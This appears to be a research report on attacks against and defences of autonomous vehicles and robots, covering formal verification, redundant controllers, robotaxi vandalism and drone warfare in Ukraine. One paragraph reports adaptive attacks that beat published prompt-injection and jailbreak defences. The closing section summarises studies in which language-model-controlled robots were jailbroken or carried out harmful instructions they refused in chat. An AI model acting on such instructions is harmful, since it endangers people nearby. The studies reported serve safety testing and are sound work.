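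Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. This is compatible with Draper Laboratory's report if the geofence problem came from the specification rather than from faulty code. But a drone's operator needs the whole aircraft to stay inside the boundary, so the red team's wider assessment is the better guide for operators. DARPA said in 2025 that nobody had yet hacked the helicopter, which is encouraging evidence about software intrusion but little evidence about whether a braking model is wrong.

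Tests of CompCert, a verified compiler, give further evidence of where proofs fail. Researchers used randomly generated programs to test several compilers, which turn source code into machine code. Fisher and colleagues report that the tests found 325 bugs across various compilers. The few in CompCert were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware, and the tests found none in its verified core. In HACMS, too, the proofs held, and the remaining problems came from what they had assumed or omitted.

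Users' mistakes can also undo the benefit. Boeing's engineers did the work on the helicopter with some help from the researchers, which shows that people other than the tools' inventors can use them. However, Draper Laboratory found that non-experts sometimes believed the tools provided stronger guarantees than they did.

### The falling cost of proof

Formal verification has been too expensive for most products. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Fisher and colleagues estimate that verification took 20 person-years, 11 for the proof and nine for the tools, compared with two to design and write the kernel.

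AI has made some proofs far easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library. That average is three times the length of the seL4 proof. Nobody has to read the proofs, because a separate program checks every step.

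The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that the code could not fail under the stated conditions. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, reports a total of 239 entry points, the places where a library receives data. It also describes bugs ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude fixed bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

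These proofs establish less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the kernel does everything its specification requires. A typical proof from the new project shows that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This corresponds to the first property that the HACMS engineers proved for the quadcopter, but not to the other two, which concern how it handles messages. The 20 person-years for seL4 are therefore not directly comparable with the cost per library.

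The new proofs also cover only programs that run one task at a time, on one type of processor and in a simplified model of Linux. Flight software usually runs several tasks at once, which makes proofs much harder. Fisher and colleagues suggest that designers can partly avoid this problem, because they can often restrict safety-critical code to one task at a time or to tightly controlled combinations.

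Even so, the results overturn advice from 2017, when Fisher and colleagues recommended against verifying existing code because it takes so much effort to reconstruct what the code is supposed to do. Claude worked on existing libraries and took its specifications from tests that their developers had already written. Theorem's own figures suggest a similar saving on another task. It says that translating 1,276 statements from a textbook on program proofs into another proof language took about two person-days, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. That is about 350 times faster, although textbook exercises are far simpler than a flight controller.

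Proofs that take little effort could matter most for updates. An operator that changes its software every month cannot spend years proving each version, but it could reasonably require a new machine-checked proof before each release. Such a proof would have helped at Pendleton only if someone had specified the right property, such as never stopping the propellers based on a single altitude sensor.

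### Recovering from a break-in: BFT++

Verification is meant to remove the flaws that let intruders in. BFT++, a method that began at the US Office of Naval Research, instead limits what an intruder can do with a flaw that nobody has found. In *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues describe a version with three controllers that run the same program. The program is compiled differently for each controller, so the code sits in different places in memory. A malicious message that takes over one copy will probably crash another.

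The third controller receives every message a few cycles late, through a queue. When one of the other copies crashes, the system empties the queue before the malicious message reaches the third controller. That controller still has a recent, clean state, so the system can continue from there while the other copies recover. For this to work, the timing must satisfy:

time to crash ≤ queue length × cycle time ≤ tolerable loss of control − recovery time

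The left side ensures that the queue is long enough to hold the malicious message until the crash reveals it. The right side keeps the queue short enough for the machine to stay safe during recovery. Suppose a drone's controller runs 50 cycles a second, the drone can tolerate 200 milliseconds without valid commands, and recovery takes 120 milliseconds. That leaves 80 milliseconds, or four cycles, for the queue. If a hijacked copy takes 100 milliseconds to crash, the queue needs five places, one more than the limit, so the method fails. A large tanker takes minutes to change direction, so its queue can be much longer.

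Mertoguno and colleagues report that BFT++ withstood attacks at Hack the Machine, a hackathon sponsored by the US Navy. This is encouraging, but hackathons usually last days, so it is weaker evidence than six weeks of attacks by a professional team with the source code. The method also lets an attacker who knows a message that crashes one copy force constant recoveries by sending it repeatedly, so the designers added filters that block a message once it has caused a crash.

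BFT++ would not help against most of the sensor attacks in the last section. A spoofed position is a valid input, so all three copies would process it normally and output the same wrong command.

A related method, YOLO, needs only one controller. Like the restart method of Abdi and colleagues, it regularly reloads clean software, but it also changes the code's layout each time so that an intruder cannot simply repeat an attack. Mertoguno and colleagues say that developers have shown it to be practical for a car's engine controller, a drone and a missile launcher. It costs less than BFT++, but the controller loses its state at every restart, a serious drawback for a drone that needs its state estimate to stay level.

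### Learned controllers that keep a drone flying

Restarting or adding extra copies will not fix a damaged motor or a sensor that someone is disturbing from outside. For these faults, researchers have trained neural networks to help fly the drone. Mertoguno and colleagues describe one that learned by trial and error in simulation. During training, the researchers imitated attacks by replacing a sensor reading or motor signal with a random number, and rewarded the network for keeping control.

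The network runs alongside the normal controller. It makes little or no change to the commands in ordinary flight and larger corrections after a fault. It needs no separate detector, so the drone does not lose time checking whether a reading is suspicious.

The trained network also helped real drones recover from sensor and actuator faults. According to Mertoguno and colleagues, most learned methods of this kind have run only in simulation, where the motors and air behave exactly as the model predicts. To make the network work on real drones, the researchers used the same filters and control software in the simulator as on the aircraft, and compared the simulated flight with the real one.

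Random numbers are a crude attack because they make a sensor disagree sharply with the others, which the network can react to. A slow spoofing drift that looks like wind gives the network no more information than it gives a conventional detector. The experiment is good evidence that the network can recover from sudden faults, but not that it can recover from carefully designed deception. The network also has no safety proof, so a Simplex-style monitor would be a sensible addition.

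### Deciding whether to continue: RobResilience

A robot under attack also has to decide whether to continue its task. *RobResilience* (Imrell, Miotto and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for this on a simulated PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. An outside program simulated attacks, such as one that stopped the left wheels, by sending messages over the robot's communication system. The robot's software then checked whether the attack had affected a part needed for the current task, whether overall performance was still acceptable, and whether an available countermeasure could solve the problem.

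The team tried eight scenarios. In the five without countermeasures, the robot finished its task only after the mildest attack and halted in the other four. With countermeasures available, it finished in two of the remaining three. In one of these, the attack slowed the left wheels and left arm. The robot restored the wheels and finished 1.8 seconds (9.0%) late. The paper is inconsistent about the third scenario. Its results table lists the task as halted, but its text describes the robot completing it after four attacks and recoveries.

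These results depend heavily on numbers that the researchers chose. The software does not measure performance. It calculates a score from the number of compromised parts:

score = e^−(a × required parts + b × other parts)

In two of the scenarios, the same attack stopped both arms while the robot was driving to a target, a task that does not need them. The outcomes differed only because of the penalty, b. With b at 0.04, the score was about 0.92 and the robot carried on, but with b at 0.20, the score fell to 0.67, below the limit of 0.72, and the robot halted. Restoring one arm raised the second score to 0.82, and the robot could finish.

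Imrell and colleagues also assumed that the robot detects every attack, that every countermeasure works, and that the attacker cannot tamper with the detector or the decision software. They call perfect detection the most pressing assumption to change. The experiment shows that the software follows its rules correctly, which is a necessary first step, but not yet that a robot using those rules would be safer. A real hospital or warehouse would have to set the penalties by measuring what the robot can still do.

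### Defences for learned perception

Partitions worked so well in HACMS partly because the camera program had no role in flying. It marked objects of a chosen colour and sent video to the ground. If a drone uses its camera to choose a landing site, the camera's output has to influence the flight. A partition can still stop a compromised camera program from taking over the motors, but it can't stop the program from outputting an unsafe landing site, such as a crowded roof.

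Designers often rely on cross-checks between sensors to catch such errors, but attackers who knew about the cross-checks have beaten them. In 2021, a team led by Yulong Cao designed objects whose shape hides them from a camera and a lidar at the same time. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against several programs that combine the two sensors, and in simulation it caused a collision in every run with an industry-grade driving system. The team also 3D-printed such an object and confirmed the effect with real sensors.

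Combining satellite navigation with other sensors has a similar weakness. In 2020, a team led by Junjie Shen spoofed only the satellite signal of cars that also used lidar and motion sensors to find their position. The attack waited for moments when the other sensors' readings were uncertain, since the software then gives the satellite reading more weight. On recorded drives, it could push a car off the road in at least 97% of attempts. Cross-checks are still useful, because each attack took much more skill than deceiving a single sensor, but a designer should not treat two sensors as independent just because they use different physics.

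Filters for hostile text have done no better against determined attackers. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its rules. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

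Those tests used typed text, so the rates do not apply directly to printed signs such as CHAI's. A sign has to be legible from a moving vehicle, and the attacker may get only a few tries. But the gap between near zero and 90% is a strong reason to distrust any filter whose designers have tested it only against old attacks. Limiting a drone's model to surveyed landing sites would probably protect it better than a filter.

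### Auto GCAS in service

The US Air Force began to put Auto GCAS, the F-16's system for avoiding ground collisions, into service in 2014. By 2019, Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven incidents.

This is the best evidence here that an automatic fallback can work outside an experiment. The emergencies were unplanned, and the system had to respond in ordinary service, with variation that a test leaves out. Counting a case as a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is hard to dispute when the pilot has passed out in a steep dive, as in the 2016 case.

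Calculating a success rate would require both the count of saves and the number of times Auto GCAS should have acted but did not. The saves also involved pilots who had lost consciousness or awareness of the ground, rather than attackers. Auto GCAS depends on correct navigation data and an accurate terrain map, and an attacker would want to falsify both. Its record supports the basic design of a monitor and a simple recovery manoeuvre, but an unmanned aircraft under attack would also need a trustworthy source of altitude.

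### Physical and cyber faults together

Most of these trials tested one kind of harm at a time. HACMS came closest to combining kinds in its last phase, when testers attached a tampered USB device to the helicopter. The attack began with physical access to the aircraft and continued in software. But the aircraft itself was undamaged, and the programme had excluded hardware attacks. RobResilience attacked several parts of a robot at once, but only through messages and in simulation.

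*SoK* argues that no single defence covers every kind of fault. Even a vehicle with several defences may survive either of two faults alone but fail when both occur together.

With an obstacle 60 metres ahead, the car from the earlier braking example stops in 52.5 metres if malicious software forces a one-second restart, and in 56 metres if its brakes are worn but the software works. With both worn brakes and a restart, it needs 71 metres and hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s.

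Testers need four runs of the same scenario to find such failures: one with no fault, one with the attack, one with the damage, and one with both. The last run is risky on a real vehicle, but a team could do it with a foam obstacle on a closed track or with a drone on a tether.

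## Deployed vehicles under physical attack

Robotaxis and military drones face people who actually want to stop or destroy them, a threat that tests with hired red teams can't fully reproduce. On city streets, attackers mostly use their hands, traffic cones or eggs, and the car may have a passenger inside. In war, trained crews use jammers, guns and missiles against machines whose owners expect to lose many of them. The records of these two kinds of attack are useful for different questions, so they need separate treatment.

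### Robotaxis in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Denver

In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against federal immigration raids, people smashed and burned cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Waymo counted at least six damaged cars (Mathews, 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*). Analysts estimate that each car costs $150,000 to $200,000, so losing all six would cost about $1 million. The passengers had already got out, and no riders or employees were hurt. The fires still endangered people nearby, because burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases such as hydrogen fluoride. It is unclear whether the crowd chose the cars because they were driverless, since people also vandalised electric scooters.

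Later attacks trapped passengers. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes one in San Francisco in January 2026. A man punched the windows of a Waymo, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill the three people inside for giving money to a robot. The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Support staff told them they would be fine with the doors locked, and that Waymo would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, he stepped back, and the car drove off.

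In a more violent attack at about 3:30 a.m. on 9 May, one man grabbed the front bumper of a Waymo at a San Francisco traffic light, and he and another man took turns hitting the windscreen, according to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*, a Chinese-language summary of the San Francisco Chronicle's story. A remote assistant noticed that the car had stopped moving and called the police. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*, support staff refused the passenger's request to move the car, and he reported a possible cut from the glass. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the attack lasted about ten minutes.

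In Denver, the attacks have been much milder but far more frequent. Waymo's investigators link one man to about 30 attacks since the company opened its service there in September 2026. He usually stops his Toyota in front of a Waymo, places traffic cones around the Waymo and throws eggs at it, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that at least one of the cars had a passenger, who said he felt safe inside.

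Reports differ on the cost of the Denver attacks. Attack of the Fanboy gives a total of about $2,000 so far, while Cuthbertson's *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs* gives $800 to $2,000 per car. Thirty cleanings at $800 would cost $24,000, 12 times the $2,000 total. The difference matters because the prosecutors' decision depends partly on whether the eggs caused damage.

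### How caution lets people trap a car

In all these cases, the trapped cars behaved much as their designers intended. A robotaxi must not hit people, so it stops when someone stands close in front of it. In the earlier barrier-function example, the permitted speed falls to zero at the boundary, and a car with a person's hand on its bumper is at that boundary. Waymo's software is more complicated, but any rule that forbids driving into people will stop the car in this situation.

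Cuthbertson explains that a cone on the bonnet stops a car because the software treats the cone as an active construction hazard that the car cannot pass. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains the safety plan it filed with California's regulator, Waymo states that a car will stop, or stay stopped, if it detects that someone has manipulated its external sensors. A car should not drive with its sensors blocked, but this precaution also lets someone immobilise it by putting a jacket over them. Griffith reports that a man in San Francisco tried this in 2024 on a car with passengers inside.

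These are attacks on liveness rather than safety, and they need no technical skill. People who step in front of a taxi know that a human driver might edge forward, reverse or shout. They can be much more confident that a robotaxi will wait. Other drivers take advantage of the same caution. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), an interview study, one rider said that other cars cut in because a robotaxi won't compete for a lane.

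### What the countermeasures cost

**Driving away** is the most direct remedy. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) raises the question of whether the car should try to escape even if it might hit the attacker or a bystander. Attacks are rare compared with harmless encounters, so even accurate software could mistake many harmless people for attackers. Griffith reports that Waymo completed 15 million trips in 2025. Suppose that someone stands close in front of the car on one trip in ten, and that 150 of those 1.5 million encounters are attacks. Software that recognised 99% of attacks and misjudged only 0.1% of harmless encounters would correctly flag about 149 attackers and wrongly flag about 1,500 other people, so the car would try to push past about ten harmless people for every attacker.

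A person could check the cameras before the car moved, which would remove many of these errors. Waymo staff can already move a car remotely, but the company's plan limits this to very rare cases, such as getting a car from a motorway lane to the shoulder, at very low speed and over a very short distance. Extending that power would let an intruder who stole a staff member's account do more harm. It still seems worthwhile to let staff back a car away at walking pace when someone is attacking it and the rear cameras show a clear path, although this would not help a car with people on all sides.

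The evidence for staying put with the doors locked comes from a few incidents that ended without serious injury. Griffith also describes five men on e-bikes who surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles and gave up after about five minutes. The passenger thought that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. But locked doors protect a passenger only while the windows hold, and a passenger has to get out if the car is set on fire, so a policy of always waiting inside would be a mistake.

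Remote staff can help without moving the car. According to Waymo's plan, they can call the police, talk to the passenger and play messages through outside speakers, including a warning to stop because the authorities are coming. They can also let police officers switch the car to manual driving. These measures carry little risk, but they depend on the attacker listening or the police arriving quickly. In the January case, officers arrived only after the car had escaped.

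California requires robotaxi companies to plan for hostile people outside the car. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's updated plan in August 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). They considered only whether the plan met the commission's requirements, so the approval is not evidence that the measures work.

**Cameras** record attackers and everyone else in view. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Waymo's cars carry as many as 29 cameras. Alessandro Acquisti, an information technology professor at MIT, told the broadcaster that privacy becomes a problem if companies use their safety duties as a pretext to collect identifiable data indiscriminately. According to Police1, Waymo says that it does not use facial recognition and that support staff may view live video during a trip in urgent cases.

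Most of these cameras are necessary for driving, so the extra loss of privacy depends mainly on how long the company keeps the footage and who can see it. A rolling recording that the car erases unless someone reports an incident would preserve most of the evidence, but the victim may not benefit from it. Barmann reports that Waymo refused to give footage of the May attack to the passenger, and that police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo pressed charges.

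**Withdrawing service** protects vehicles and passengers, but residents lose the service. Waymo took its cars out of downtown Los Angeles during the 2025 protests but continued elsewhere in the region. Its plan also includes routing other cars around a trouble spot once one car has found it, and keeping cars away from events such as parades. If a company withdraws too readily, a few people can end its service in a neighbourhood. Blind people may have fewer alternatives, and groups representing them were among those who supported Waymo's expansion.

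**Prosecution** follows an attack, but it could prevent many more because some people attack repeatedly. In 2024, prosecutors accused one man of vandalising Waymo cars 17 times (San Francisco District Attorney, 2024). He pleaded not guilty, and Waymo also sued him, The Independent reported. A year later, San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) announced four vandalism counts against another man. Including the Denver case, three people allegedly carried out about 50 attacks.

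Attacks on vehicles are simpler to prosecute when they cause physical damage. When a man repeatedly egged Waymo robotaxis in Denver, prosecutors first called it a civil matter because they saw no damage, although police have photographs and video of him, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones* cites a former US attorney for Colorado who argued that the cleaning costs probably amount to criminal mischief. The prosecutors have since begun to collect evidence of damage. In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man on suspicion of vandalism after a bystander filmed someone on top of a Waymo pulling devices off the roof, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

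### How often street attacks happen

Neither Waymo nor any US agency appears to publish a regular count of attacks on robotaxis. The available numbers come from police files, court cases and news stories, each with its own definition of an attack.

Arizona police reports recorded at least 21 attacks on Waymo's vans in 2018, including one by a man with a handgun, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018* (2019). These reports are incomplete because Waymo or its drivers often declined to seek prosecution. Ahwatukee Foothills News' *Waymo endures accidents and harassment in Chandler* (2021) counted at least 20 police call-outs in 18 months, but that total includes both harassment and ordinary crashes.

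Crash reports are more systematic, but most crashes are not attacks, and the reports can leave out attacks that involve no crash, such as a smashed window. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 219 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. The car was stationary in 82 of the 2026 crashes.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one, a driver cut off a Waymo and reversed into it twice, apparently on purpose. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, which gives a rough rate of about one serious deliberate ramming per 100 million miles. Because this estimate rests on one case, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The review also leaves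 out all attacks with eggs, cones or fists, so it is little help in estimating how often someone traps a car.

The Denver case shows how misleading a local attack rate can be. Thirty attacks in about 12 weeks on a fleet of 100 cars is about one attack per car every 40 weeks. But if one man carried out all of them, a single arrest could bring the rate close to zero, and the rate can't be used to estimate the risk in Phoenix or Atlanta.

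### Loss rates in war

Battlefield figures are much larger, but most come from people with a reason to shape them. Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible* cites an estimate by Latvia's security service that drones cause 70% to 80% of casualties on both sides in Ukraine. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that drones hit 819,737 Russian targets in 2025, according to hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026). He gave only Russian losses and did not say how many drones Ukraine had launched. If each target took one hit and 20% to 40% of drones succeeded, the total would imply 2 million to 4 million flights.

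In 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, fail to reach their targets. The failure rate depends on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, kept his own statistics and reported the same year that 43% of his unit's flights hit the intended target. The hit rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions the crew had to turn down because of weather, faults or jamming.

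Jajcay's two figures describe the same unit over the same period, so the choice of denominator alone can halve a success rate. His record covers only that unit, but it includes failures, which official totals usually omit. Both figures combine losses to jamming, gunfire, faults and pilot error.

Ukrainian officials publish the share of Russia's long-range attack drones that Ukraine stops. The older models, called Shaheds, have propellers, while newer ones such as the Geran-4 have jet engines. The figures below come from The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026) and UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*.

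| Who gave the figure | Drones covered | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| President Zelensky | 2,730 jet drones launched in September 2026 | About 55% |
| Ukraine's General Staff | Geran-4 jet drones, three-month average | Nearly 60% |
| Commander-in-chief Drapatyi, 6 December 2026 | Jet drones | At least 80% |
| Commander-in-chief Drapatyi, 6 December 2026 | Older propeller drones | 95% to 100%, depending on weather |

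The figures for jet drones may all be accurate, because defences could have improved during the autumn. However, the General Staff reports 80% during individual attacks, so Drapatyi's figure may describe good days rather than the average. The lower estimates are safer for planning.

Many other totals lack a usable denominator. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones between January and October 2026, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026*. Fakti.bg's *Atlantic Council* (2026) attributes to Ukrainian units an estimate that they have shot down over 400,000 Russian drones this year. Most must be small front-line drones, and nobody has published how many of that type Russia flew. Launch counts also include decoys, which carry no warhead and are meant to draw fire.

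Even basic counts of jet drones conflict. Zambian Observer's *Ukrainian Drone Pilots Admit Struggling to Catch Russia’s New High-Speed Jet Drones* gives more than 1,400 in the first half of 2026, while *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* dates their large-scale use to June and counts about 350 that month. The two may define a jet drone differently, but neither explains the gap.

Armies also have good reasons to hide the causes of losses. If Ukraine revealed that a jammer stopped half the drones on one frequency, Russia would change the frequency. In an analysis for iPress, Donald Hill calls Ukraine's Lima jamming system effective against drones and missiles but gives no rate. Ukraine's air force usually counts the drones it shot down and the drones it jammed in a single total. Public video is biased in a different way, because units have much more reason to post their hits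 than their misses.

Hill reports that of more than 300 Ukrainian crews who flew interceptor drones in 2025, 170 brought down nothing, while 66 brought down more than ten drones each. Many of the unsuccessful crews were new and lacked training and equipment, and a pilot may need six months to become effective. The same interceptor drone gives very different results with different crews, which an average success rate would hide.

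There is no good public estimate of how many drones are shot down by gunfire alone. Ukraine's mobile gun teams use machine guns, searchlights and thermal cameras, and Hill reports that Russia has begun to steer some Shaheds at these teams. In one case, a second Shahed struck a team while it was firing at the first. Losses of large drones are easier to count. The Associated Press reported in April 2025 that Houthi forces in Yemen had shot down seven American Reaper drones in under six weeks. At about $30 million each, the drones were worth more than $200 million.

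### How designers responded to jamming

A remotely piloted drone becomes easier to jam as it approaches its target, because it flies away from its operator and often towards the jammer. Radio power falls with the square of the distance. With similar antennas and a clear path, the jammer's advantage at the drone's receiver is:

jamming ratio = (jammer power ÷ operator power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

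If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator's 1-watt transmitter and 1 kilometre from a 10-watt jammer, the jamming signal it receives is 10 × 10² = 1,000 times stronger than the operator's. At 100 metres from the jammer, with the operator still about 10 kilometres away, the jamming signal is 100,000 times stronger.

Crews first responded by changing frequency, either moving to less common bands or using radios that hop between channels. If the jammer must spread its power over 100 channels, the two ratios fall to 10 and 1,000. A good radio might cope with a ratio of 10 but probably not 1,000. The other side can then widen its jamming or learn to follow the hops, so each improvement may last only weeks or months.

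Long-range drones that rely on satellite navigation have a similar problem. Ukrainian spoofing has sent Russian drones off course, and some ended up in Belarus. Russia fitted the drones with multi-element antennas, which can reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. An antenna with N elements can block signals from at most N − 1 directions, so the defender can respond with more jammers.

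**Fibre-optic control** replaces the radio link with a thin glass cable that unwinds from a spool on the drone. Russia began to use such drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed. Because the cable carries the video and commands, radio jamming has no effect on them. But the design adds physical weaknesses to the system. The spool's weight leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries, and the cable limits the drone's range, can snag or break, and can be followed back towards the crew. Shotguns and nets work as well against these drones as against other small drones.

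**Visual navigation** lets a long-range drone continue without satellite signals. The drone compares camera images of the ground with stored images, or estimates its movement from one frame to the next. This independent check could expose the slow spoofing drift in the earlier hovering example. It works poorly in fog, in darkness and over featureless surfaces such as water or fresh snow. Errors in frame-by-frame estimates also build up unless the drone sometimes recognises a known place.

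**AI guidance in the last stretch** of a drone's flight counters jamming, which is strongest there. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software tracks it and steers the drone after the link fails. At 100 km/h, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. A vehicle moving at 40 km/h covers 200 metres in that time, so a drone that flew to the target's last known position would miss. The software can lose the target in smoke or switch to a similar object, and nobody can call the drone off once the link has failed.

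Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank, wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures are estimates rather than the results of a controlled trial, and nobody has shown that drones with and without the software attacked similar targets in similar conditions. An improvement is easy to believe because the software removes a major cause of failure, but its size is less certain and will change as defenders adapt.

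Interceptors that hunt long-range drones are limited by their speed, which better guidance cannot increase. Zambian Observer reports that, according to operators, an interceptor generally has to be 25% faster than its target, while the new jet-powered drones can exceed 300 km/h. From 5 kilometres behind, an interceptor at 375 km/h catches a 300 km/h drone in four minutes, after flying 25 kilometres. At 315 km/h, it needs 20 minutes and 105 kilometres, and its battery would probably be empty by then. One squadron commander said that success depends on luck, the pilot's skill and catching the drone when it slows down to turn.

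### Hardening each drone or building more of them

All of these protections add cost, and people disagree about whether to buy them. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, favoured quantity in a July 2025 memorandum that told the armed forces to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. Jajcay came to a different view after his time in Ukraine. He would advise NATO armies against buying cheap first-person-view drones and thought more sophisticated weapons were a better investment.

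For a drone that flies only once, the basic comparison is:

cost per completed mission = (price of the drone + other costs of each attempt) ÷ chance of success

Suppose a cheap drone costs $500, a hardened one costs $1,500, and each attempt also takes $1,000 worth of crew time, transport and risk. These prices and the success rates below are illustrative.

| Jamming | Success rate, cheap / hardened | Cost per success, drone only, cheap / hardened | Cost per success, all costs, cheap / hardened |
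|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50% / 65% | $1,000 / $2,300 | $3,000 / $3,800 |
| Moderate | 20% / 60% | $2,500 / $2,500 | $7,500 / $4,200 |
| Heavy | 5% / 50% | $10,000 / $3,000 | $30,000 / $5,000 |

If only the drone's price counts, hardening is worthwhile when it raises the success rate by a larger factor than it raises the price. Bondar's ranges imply that autonomous navigation multiplies the success rate by 3.5 to 8, so on her figures a drone with it could cost at least three times as much and still be the better purchase. Each failed attempt also incurs the other costs, which strengthens the case for hardening. The cheap drone does best where jamming is light and crews are plentiful.

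The formula treats failures as independent, which favours large numbers of cheap drones. If each drone has a 20% chance of hitting, 11 drones give a 91% chance of at least one hit. But if all of them use the same frequency and a jammer blocks it on 15% of days, no number of drones can raise the chance above 85%. A mixed group, with some drones on radio and others on fibre, would handle this common-cause problem better than a larger group of identical ones.

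Russia's jet drones, which rely on speed for protection, allow the same question to be tested with real, if uncertain, interception rates. If Ukraine stops 95% of propeller drones, Russia has to launch 20 for each one that gets through. At the 55% rate for jets in September, Russia needs about 2.2 jets, so a jet would be worth up to nine times the price of a propeller drone. At the 80% rate that Drapatyi gave in December, it needs five, and a jet would be worth up to four times the price. But if Ukraine stops 99% of propeller drones, a jet would be worth up to 20 times the price, even at the December rate. Drapatyi's range for propeller drones, 95% to 100%, includes both cases, so the published rates are too imprecise to show which drone is the better buy.

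A drone that never reaches its target can still help the side that launched it. The Kyiv Independent reports that F-16s account for 40% of the jet drones Ukraine brings down, and that the aircraft are short of air-to-air missiles. A cheap drone that uses up one of those missiles makes the next attack easier. Cost per completed mission does not account for this advantage of launching many drones.

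For vehicles that are supposed to return, the cost per flight is the price multiplied by the chance of losing the vehicle, plus fuel and crew. A $30 million aircraft lost once in 1,000 flights costs $30,000 a flight in losses, which may be reasonable if it carries sensors that no small drone can. If an enemy with good missiles raises the loss rate to once in 50 flights, that cost rises to $600,000. The owner then has to protect the aircraft better, keep it farther from the enemy, or use something cheaper.

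## Evidence on intentional and accidental misuse

Passwords and locked doors do little to stop misuse by people who are allowed to use a vehicle, and even the verified software in DARPA's helicopter carries out an authorised user's commands. Some owners, operators, passengers and customers give harmful commands on purpose, while others misjudge what a machine can do or is doing.

### Robots that accept harmful instructions

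Unlike a conventional robot, which carries out any valid command, a robot run by a language model could in principle refuse a harmful one, as chatbots often do. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) showed that people could manipulate such robots into harmful actions, and the researchers warned the robots' makers before publishing. More recent tests suggest that such robots often take harmful actions when given plain instructions, without any manipulation.

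*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when answering only in text, but 18% to 25% when controlling a simulated two-armed robot. On a real robot, six models that commanded gripper positions refused in 18% of 612 trials, and three that commanded the joints refused in 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

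Some models failed to recognise the objects, but that doesn't explain the whole drop. When the researchers told the models what the objects were, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 text samples but in none of the simulated trials with gripper control. The refusal rates depend on the choice of tasks. Each task had only one wording, and one task was to stab a doll, which wouldn't hurt anyone.

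*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models controlling a simulated medical robot. On average, the models complied with 54.4% of 270 harmful instructions. An average across so many models is a poor guide to how the particular model a hospital buys would behave.

In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a cheap robot arm and gave it three harmful household instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. The other 11 attempts failed through clumsiness, so a better arm would probably have done more harm. When Grover then showed the same model the opening camera images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones.

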